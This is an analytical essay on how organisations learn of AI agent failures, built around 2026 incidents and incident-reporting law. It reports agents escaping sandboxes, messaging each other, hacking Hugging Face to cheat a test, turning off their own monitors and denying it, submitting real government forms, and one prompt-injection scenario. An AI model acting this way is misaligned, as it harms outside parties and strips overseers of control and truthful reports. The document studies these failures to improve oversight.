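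Field data can fill some of this gap. Peter Madsen, who co-wrote the launch study, and his colleagues examined NASA's records of mission anomalies from 1989 to 2010. According to the BYU News article *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, staff catalogued near misses better and used them more when leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. Columbia flew during a period when staff reported few near misses. The leaders' behaviour may not have caused the difference, because other things at NASA changed over those two decades.

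A workplace trial would give a better answer, and companies that hand hundreds of jobs a week to AI agents could run one quickly. They could show the agent's failure history to a random half of the people who assign the work, then compare how many jobs each half withholds and how many of the approved jobs fail. Running the withheld jobs in an isolated copy of the system would also show how often the caution had been necessary.

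## AI developers' own tests in 2026: earlier escapes and the decision to run again

A team at OpenAI saw AI agents get onto the internet without permission as early as late May 2026. On 5 July, OpenAI staff found that agents in a hacking test had taken control of one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its hacking tests two days later. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the resumed tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

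The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the fullest account of what its staff knew. A developer that tests its own model both keeps the failure record and decides whether to run the next test. The warning at OpenAI therefore had to get from one team to another, within six weeks, whereas the warning before the Three Mile Island accident had to pass between companies.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

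OpenAI measures how well its models can hack so that it can decide what safeguards they need before release. In July it used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. For these runs, OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking in its products, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another. All the agents could still reach the same internal store of software packages, because they needed to install programs.

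Over the following weeks, agents used this store to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Some eventually broke into Hugging Face's servers and part of OpenAI's network, mostly to try to cheat on the test.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. ExploitGym's builders had warned that some tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI later studied the agents' messages, it found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join in.

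Two incidents in May had also begun with OpenAI unintentionally giving agents impossible tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training needed some online files but had no internet access, and it tried to get out through the store. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it.

Comparing the May events with the list of unsolved tasks could have shown which tasks were risky to assign. But OpenAI had no obvious reason to read the list that way, since a task that no model can solve usually just marks the limit of the models' ability. Removing all 198 unsolved tasks would also have made the test less useful, because a new model might be the first to solve some of them. A less drastic precaution would have been to limit how long agents could work on them.

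### Three warnings in six weeks

The first warning came around 26 May, when an internal team noticed that an agent was using the messages in the store and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not identify the team or say whom it told.

On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious activity on the research network, and the on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. They advised that the run did not need to stop.

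OpenAI has not published their reasons, but a hacking test makes this type of alert hard to judge, because an agent told to attack software will look suspicious to a security tool even when it is doing what it should. The staff asked where the activity was coming from and got a correct and reassuring answer. They also needed to ask whether the agents were staying inside the test, and they already had enough information to see that the agents were not.

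The third warning was harder to miss. The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it, created an account and installed programs. They took the store offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt store running, with its known weaknesses fixed.

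That same day OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes the store's software, about the flaw the agents had used. But news of the agents' behaviour had still not reached OpenAI's own managers. According to OpenAI, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time, even though on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the incident those leaders were handling.

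| Date (2026) | What happened | Who at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff, who let the run continue |
| 5 July | Responders found the store compromised | Responders and their leaders, who did not know about the message board |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | Whoever approved the restart |
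| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | Staff who contacted it the next day as a customer |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents | Security staff, then senior management |

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits this case better than it fits Three Mile Island. The leaders dealing with the July incident knew about a software flaw, while other staff knew that agents had been talking to one another and escaping. Nobody had to hide anything for each group to end up with a true but partial account.

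The two documents OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. OpenAI writes in the technical report that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post that they "should have".

### The restart on 7 July

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, reviewed part of the incident at OpenAI's invitation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that on 7 July "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments". Neither they nor OpenAI says who gave it. It is also unknown whether that person had heard about the May observation or the June alert. The leaders who handled the July incident may not have been the ones who approved the restart.

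Restarting was a reasonable decision for someone who knew only about the events of 5 July, because engineers had fixed the software flaw and rebuilt the system. The fix would have been much less reassuring to someone who also knew about May and June, when agents in different runs had already been escaping. The escapes had gone on for six weeks, and the agents were likely to look for another way out.

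The rebuild also made the problem look smaller, because it wiped the message board and left no trace of the agents' conversations in the new store. But the model that did most of the damage, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, had been in training while the message board existed and agents could reach the internet. Wiping the store did not remove any habits the model had learned. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond their permitted tools, and that this behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

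The evidence for this was in the training logs, but OpenAI didn't search them for it until after the break-in. BP had similarly left its start-up data at Texas City unexamined. OpenAI had monitors, AI systems that read an agent's written reasoning and actions and flag misbehaviour. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the hacking tests.

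OpenAI restarted the tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, researchers launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The earliest run in their data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached the outside internet about three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July.

A small overnight trial might therefore have revealed that the repair had failed before most of the agents started, but only if somebody had been watching for internet access. The timeline lists three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store on 6 July, all of which failed. Those failures were weak evidence that the repair worked, because the test was very short. The timeline doesn't show who made the attempts or whether anyone at OpenAI saw the results.

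Someone who knew about the earlier warnings might still have approved the restart in July, since the on-call staff in June knew about the message board and let the run continue. But the person approving the restart could have considered the two earlier warnings together with a compromised system. A handover from the June staff could also have included a contingency plan, as in I-PASS, to stop every run if agents began leaving messages again. Agents were doing so by the afternoon of 8 July, more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers began.

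### Hugging Face's announcement

Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attackers had taken any of its data. OpenAI's own tests had caused the break-in, but the staff who made contact had not yet connected the two.

On 19 July a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials in the research network. Investigators found Hugging Face users' credentials among files the agents had saved, and on 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in, a detail that Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls his favourite from OpenAI's talk about the incident at a security conference in August. OpenAI learned that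 it was the attacker while trying to warn Hugging Face, and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's staff might have made the connection more easily with a better record of what happened in May. OpenAI's timeline now includes agents using other people's credentials on Hugging Face's website on 26 May, during separate research that OpenAI has not linked to the July break-in. If the team that noticed the forbidden internet access had recorded where the agents went, and the staff who read Hugging Face's announcement had seen that record, those staff would have had good reason to check their own tests on 17 July. The tests were still running, and on 19 July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. A check on 17 July could have prevented that, although the break-in at Hugging Face had already happened.

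Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes from the technical report that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. This is right for July, but in June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool did raise an alert, and people investigated it.

### What the reviewers could examine

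Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

They also corrected the common explanation, given in news reports, that the attack was an attempt to steal the test's answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers, and most of those that joined the attack were trying to learn how the test was scored so they could avoid being caught cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not in fact check how the agents had got their answers. A developer who read only the common explanation might respond by guarding the answers more closely, which would not have removed the agents' main reason for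 breaking in.

The review covered much less of what OpenAI's staff had done. OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the reviewers, all about the agents. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the full report, lists several subjects that were outside its scope:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked;
- how far the agents had penetrated the systems they attacked;
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident;
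- whether its planned remedies would work.

The review also excluded the earlier events in training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own network. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before the store was rebuilt. For the rest of that period, they had OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical steps. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

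No outsider has published an examination of the decision to restart. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board could trace who knew what on the morning of the Texas City explosion, but the public has only OpenAI's account of 7 July, which lacks that detail. More may come out in court. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and 15 states have told the company to preserve its documents.

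The reviewers disclosed that they took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they write that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their findings.

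There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. As AI incidents get larger, people will increasingly learn about past failures from AI-written summaries, which may be too favourable to the AI systems they describe.

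Forlini points out that the published record also omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. The reviewers do report that OpenAI told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned them that they would fail if they used another. Another developer planning a similar test could learn that such a warning is not enough, but could not compare OpenAI's wording with its own.

It is hard to know how much this record should worry OpenAI's customers. The reviewers attribute only about 5% of the agents involved to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without its usual safeguards. In early experiments that it designed itself after the break-in, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses in its products could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A hundredfold reduction applied evenly to 700 attackers would still leave seven, and a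 single agent had found the credentials that brought in hundreds of others.

### New rules for stopping and restarting

In August OpenAI promised to change how it responds to such warnings. It is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The list will include attempts to escape a sandbox and unauthorised communication between agents, both of which staff had noticed in May. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response and who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart.

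OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when monitors detect something suspicious. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

This rule might have changed the outcome in June, when the on-call staff decided that the evidence was not strong enough to justify stopping the run. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false. The alert was correct, because agents were using the store in ways OpenAI had not allowed. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so it would have helped only if OpenAI had classed the June activity that way. Responders who think strange behaviour is normal in a hacking test could still give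 it a low rating.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is probably optimistic as a guide to the next incident. When its researchers reviewed old logs, they used what they had learned from this incident to improve their monitoring methods. If the current monitors include those improvements, the estimate comes partly from testing them on the same incident that was used to improve them. An alert a day before the break-in would also have come much later than the one staff received on 27 June.

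OpenAI's description of the new rules doesn't mention any requirement that the person who approves a restart read earlier alerts about the same test. A named manager with clear authority could still approve a restart knowing only about the latest incident, as may have happened on 7 July. OpenAI could close this gap by attaching to each restart request a list of every earlier alert about the test and what staff did about each one.

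OpenAI was more careful about restarting after the break-in than it had been on 7 July. It disabled ExploitGym completely. Each piece of research, including less risky hacking tests, needed its own review before resuming, and OpenAI restricted what the agents could reach. It also paused its largest planned training run while it did smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Unlike the people who approved the July restart, managers now had a public disaster to justify the delay.

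### Agents that switched off the alarms

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing internal programming work had interfered with its monitoring. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It based this on an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's chat app. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), a second agent removed its own monitor on 6 October while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. But The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives 6 October as the date OpenAI discovered this.

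OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. In June the alert reached the on-call staff, who could investigate it. If an agent disables the alerts, there may be no record of the failure and the security team may never learn of it. The second agent's denial would also have misled a programmer who relied on its account to decide whether the software was ready to use.

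OpenAI does not yet know why the agents did this. It is considering whether they followed instructions too zealously or have a more general tendency to avoid monitoring. In both cases, the agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and decided that routine instructions allowed them to weaken the protections. Clearer instructions should help if the agents misread the ones they had, but agents that tend to avoid monitoring might find another excuse. Until OpenAI knows which explanation is right, managers would be safer giving such work only to agents that cannot change their own monitors. OpenAI is working on making such changes harder for agents.

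The October disclosures are some evidence that OpenAI has become quicker to share its failures. It published both cases within about two and a half weeks, and Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI listed no outside party as affected. By contrast, its August conference talk about the agents' activities in May came about ten weeks after the first warning that month. OpenAI also promised more reviews and stricter safety requirements, but the disclosures do not show whether the new rules on stopping and restarting are in force, or whether anyone checks an agent's history before giving it the next job.

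### Tests at other developers

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, disclosed on 30 July that its AI models had also breached three real organisations, in tests dating back to April that it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). By then OpenAI had restarted its own tests and its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Even a careful manager at OpenAI could not have learned about Anthropic's breaches from the public record on 7 July.

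Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. Anthropic had a strong reason to be thorough because it was searching its own logs after an accident at a competitor, so the miss suggests that first counts are usually too low. A developer that reports fewer escapes than another may have safer models, or it may have searched less carefully.

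Developers also hire outside companies, such as the AI security firm Irregular, to test their models, so information about a failure can be passed on or lost there too. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the British government's AI Security Institute as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's description does not establish whether one developer's trouble with a test became known to the next developer that used a similar one.

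A contractor that sees failures at several clients is in much the same position as Babcock & Wilcox was in 1978. Its clients compete with one another and may insist on confidentiality, so it has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. A client could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance that the contractor may warn others about a fault in a test environment without naming the client or describing its model. The contractor could then tell everyone using a particular set-up that agents had reached the internet from it and that they should check their own, while revealing few trade secrets.

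Public reporting can't yet be relied on to fill the gap, because European reporting duties may not cover a model that was never on the market, The Next Web notes. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Wijk and colleagues cite a section on agents that broke their constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. METR published the report on 19 May, seven weeks before OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test in which more than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved.

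## What organisations that deploy AI are told about past failures

OpenAI's staff could have searched their own logs before they restarted the hacking tests in July. A company that uses one of OpenAI's models has no access to those logs. The company has to rely on what the developer publishes, what its contract requires the developer to disclose, and what journalists find out.

A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to work, often one that somebody else built. Suppose a finance manager is deciding whether to let an AI agent read invoices, log in to the bank and pay her company's suppliers. Before she agrees, she wants to know whether this agent, or another built on the same model, has ever paid the wrong person, gone beyond its instructions or misreported what it had done.

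### What the manager can read

Someone at an organisation that deploys AI who wanted to learn about a model's past failures would probably start with the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model on its pre-release tests. A card can describe serious failures in those tests, but not what happened to customers afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that pre-release tests look for failures the developer anticipates, under controlled conditions, and that real use may produce others.

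The card also describes only the model, which is one part of the manager's agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists other parts where a failure can start, including the agent's standing instructions, the software that connects the model to its tools, and the tools themselves. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes that left the machine unusable, which the same model could not have done without that access.

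In the European Union, some AI systems will have to come with instructions for use. *Article 13* of the AI Act (on the European Commission's website) requires these to cover the system's purpose, its accuracy in tests, how people should supervise it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances of use that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The company that puts the system on the market, which the law calls the provider, can meet the last requirement without disclosing any past failures.

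Suppose a system for sorting job applications has wrongly rejected 400 people whose CVs were scanned images. The provider could warn that accuracy may fall on scanned documents. This warning would help an employer who already uses the system, much as Dunn's rule would have helped the crew at Three Mile Island even if they had not known the history behind it. An employer still deciding whether to buy the system would also want to know that it had wrongly rejected 400 people, and how many applications it had handled in total.

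The finance manager may not get such instructions, because the Act requires them only for high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications but not paying invoices.

She can also search public incident databases. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, name the AI Incident Database as one of the most prominent. Members of the public submit incidents to it, and editors filter and publish them. The OECD runs a monitor that collects reports from the news media. If an agent at another company paid the wrong supplier, the case would appear in these databases only if somebody submitted it or told a journalist. A company that had recovered its money would have little reason to do either.

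Wei and Heim conclude that independent databases of AI incidents lack support from industry and government and often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, whereas an American directory of dam incidents draws on federal programmes, engineers and private collections. Ezell and colleagues note that the AI databases also usually leave out sensitive material, such as an agent's written reasoning, which an investigator may need to work out why the agent failed. A manager also couldn't learn from a list of failures how many payments an agent had made correctly.

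Developers also publish reports on individual incidents, as OpenAI did after the break-in at Hugging Face. These can be very detailed, but the manager has to know about the incident before she can look for the report.

A contract could require the vendor to notify her, so that she doesn't have to search. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

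If such a clause covers only incidents that affect the customer's own data, the manager will not hear about a payment that went wrong at another company. She needs a clause that covers serious failures of the same agent at any customer. A large bank might be able to negotiate one, but a small firm that accepts standard terms online probably can't. If the vendor builds its product on another company's model, it can pass on only what that company has disclosed to it.

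### Who must inform whom

Lawmakers have begun to require reports of AI failures, but most of the reports go to public authorities.

| Rule | Who informs whom | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | Supplying a high-risk system | With the system |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider informs distributors and, where applicable, deployers | Reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act | No fixed number of days |
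| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer informs provider, then importer or distributor and authorities | Serious incident | Immediately |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model informs companies that build it into their own systems | Supplying the model | No incident deadline |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of one of the most powerful general-purpose models informs the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
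| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system informs national authorities | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model informs the state's emergency office | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
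| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | Developer of a frontier model informs the state | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours |
| US practices of 16 October 2026 | Developer or tester informs affected parties, business partners and government | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary |

Article 72 also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting data on how their systems perform in use, some of it from deployers. It does not require them to share that data with other deployers.

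The EU postponed many of the requirements for high-risk AI systems in a law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for the systems in Annex I, which covers AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Articles 13 and 20 have the same dates. Article 55 and California's law already apply. New York's and Illinois' laws take effect at the beginning of 2027.

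The thresholds exclude most of what a deployer would want to know. The EU's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, limits serious incidents to those that lead to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. If an agent paid £8,000 to the wrong supplier, the error would probably not qualify.

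California's definition is narrower. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

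Only the last of these can apply before anybody gets hurt. The case that comes closest to meeting it happened in October, when an OpenAI agent removed its own monitor and then told a programmer it had not. OpenAI would have to report this only if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) judges that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the reporting threshold in any of the three states. It also finds no federal law that clearly requires a report.

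OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the European AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta note that European law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in, since it caused none of the harms the law lists. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

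### How a second employer might find out

Suppose two employers use the same system to sort job applications after the EU's rules take effect. The first finds that the system has been unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants. Under *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must also stop using the system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed.

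The European Commission's *Article 73* then gives the provider up to 15 days to report the incident to the national authority, counted from when the provider or the employer became aware of it. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must immediately notify the Commission.

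None of these steps requires anyone to inform the second employer. It might find out if the authority ordered a recall or the provider revised the instructions. The most direct route is described in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*. A provider that has reason to think a system breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

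Article 20 would help the second employer only if the provider accepted that its system was at fault. If the provider concluded that the first employer had supplied unsuitable data, it could regard the system as lawful and say nothing to other customers, even if some were about to make the same mistake. AECL similarly reassured hospitals about the Therac-25 after blaming an injury on a faulty switch.

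If a notice gave the second employer reason to think that normal use of the system was dangerous, Article 26 would require the employer to stop using it. For an assigner who has received a failure record, this is a stronger rule than BP's supervisors had at Texas City. The rule also gives the provider a commercial reason to delay a warning, because one notice could lead every customer to suspend the product at once.

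Discussion in the United States also tends to leave out deployers. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides from the May workshop, defines incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. It defines information sharing as an exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, none of which covers a deployer such as a finance manager.

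On 16 October NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a summary by a law firm, describes them as mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they can also apply to deployers. The agencies ask these organisations to notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, and to share lessons with business partners, such as other developers and the companies that supply tests and computing. A deployer whose systems were not compromised might not learn of the incident until the developer published a report.

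One of the practices is closer to what the finance manager needs. An organisation that follows it carries out a structured risk assessment before it starts training, testing or deploying an agent, and starts or resumes work only when its leaders are satisfied with the risk. Under another, the leaders document the decision to resume and the risk they have accepted. If the manager's company adopted both, somebody would at least have to ask what had gone wrong before.

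### The Medicare portal

One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs the site, was not using the agent, so the incident is a test of how a developer warns an outside organisation affected by its agent.

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to inform the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, puts the delay from breach to notice at 84 days. So OpenAI probably took about 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to report it.

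OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. It had contacted Hugging Face on the day it connected the break-in there to its agents. Even a message that OpenAI was still investigating would have been enough for Services Australia to check its own logs or look for the weakness the agent had used.

A stricter reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay, because the deadlines run from the day somebody becomes aware of an incident. Services Australia would have received the warning after about 69 days under a 15-day limit, or about 57 under New York's 72-hour limit, instead of 84. Neither limit would have applied, since the breach did not clearly meet any of the legal thresholds and, under the state laws, reports go to the state rather than to Services Australia. OpenAI would have needed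 better monitoring to shorten the 54 days before it became aware of the breach.

At Anthropic, slow detection accounted for nearly all of another delay. On 18 July, one of its models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia, and Anthropic did not notice for 72 days, according to TechRadar. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in late September and informed the police in early October. A police force investigating a false tip needs to know quickly that no person sent it, and the police criticised the delay.

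It also matters which inbox at Services Australia a developer emails, because a message to a general address can meet a deadline without reaching anyone who can act on it. Lawmakers could require developers to contact a named security official and to keep trying until that person replies.

The October practices would have asked OpenAI to notify Services Australia, but the agencies published them too late. A TechRadar author criticises the practices because the agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the organisations that agents had harmed was doing either. He is right that the practices offer victims little guidance, but they do ask developers to notify victims, and Services Australia needed notification most.

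### How complete the public record is

TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or tests between July and October 2026. The author counts more than 80, using company reports and other documented cases. About half of the incidents he discusses reached an outside party. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in a high number, but different counting methods could also explain the gap.

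In another case at Anthropic, one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that. According to Hoefer, it submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. A database could count this as one incident, two episodes or 20 applications, depending on its method. Sidhu and colleagues list how to treat repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems.

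The numbers also depend on what each company chooses to publish. According to Fischer and Presta, Google did not confirm that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They say the public found out after nearly two months, while a TechRadar article says it took roughly four months from the breach in May. The two counts probably start from different dates.

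Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports and added information to another 7% that somebody else had also filed. If the regulator had relied on a single group, it would have missed some collisions and known less about others.

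No comparable estimate exists for AI agents in ordinary use. In a study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. The study covered technical faults, not agents that exceed their instructions, but it suggests that a developer that counted only the failures its monitors caught would miss a large share.

Government reporting systems are also rare. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for AI risks, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The result depends on the choice of countries and on what they had published.

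### Near misses and liability

A manager who read only about the incidents that the law covers would learn little about near misses, because the EU's definition mainly concerns harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does so for AI. The October practices, however, invite companies to report near misses to NIST and the National Security Agency. They define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

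Hoefer argues that a large collection of such reports could show which safeguards fail repeatedly and which alarming events rarely lead to harm. Deployers need both kinds of information but will benefit only if the agencies publish what they learn. A summary could omit the company's name and still include the type of task, the tools the agent had, what it did and how many similar jobs it had completed.

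The main difficulty is persuading companies to report. A useful report includes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. The law firm writing in the National Law Review advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations and after-action reports where appropriate, so that the companies can keep legal protection against disclosure. That advice makes sense for the company, but its customers may never see the best account of a failure.

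The objection is weaker for hacking charges. The main American law against computer misuse requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta write that companies are mostly not responsible when an agent acts by itself. But a customer who loses money could still sue for breach of contract or negligence. Keeping poor records also carries a legal risk if, as the law firm expects, the voluntary practices become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable.

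Wei and Heim's review of nine industries suggests separating reporting systems meant for learning from those used for punishment. Systems that combine the two are rare, because fear of a fine discourages people from reporting voluntarily. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. An AI version could have separate channels for developers' engineers, testing companies and deployers, while regulators kept their own powers to investigate and penalise. The case for mandatory reporting is much stronger for deaths and serious injuries, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to report them voluntarily.

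Security concerns can justify withholding some details of a failure, but they don't justify withholding the fact that it occurred. A report that explains how an agent escaped its controls could help somebody else repeat it, so there is good reason to withhold the method until the developer has fixed the weakness. Logs may also contain customers' private data. The finance manager can postpone a launch or lower the agent's payment limit without knowing the exact commands it used.

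### What an investigator would look for

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to send money to a different account, and the agent follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues would look for three kinds of cause. The agent's software may have failed to filter the text (a system factor), somebody planted the text and the agent had access to the company's main account (contextual factors), and the agent treated text in an invoice as an instruction (a cognitive error).

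Other deployers need to know which causes of a failure also apply to them. An incorrect payment, for example, may result from both a missing filter, which only the vendor can repair, and the agent's access to money, which deployers can limit themselves. A report that reads only "an agent made an incorrect payment" would not help them decide whether to seek a repair or limit access.

This case would also fall outside the October definition of a control incident, which covers only actions that nobody instructed, because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. They made this distinction because an agent that breaks its limits unprompted is a different problem from one that an attacker has tricked. But for the finance manager the money is gone in both cases, so a useful failure record would include both.

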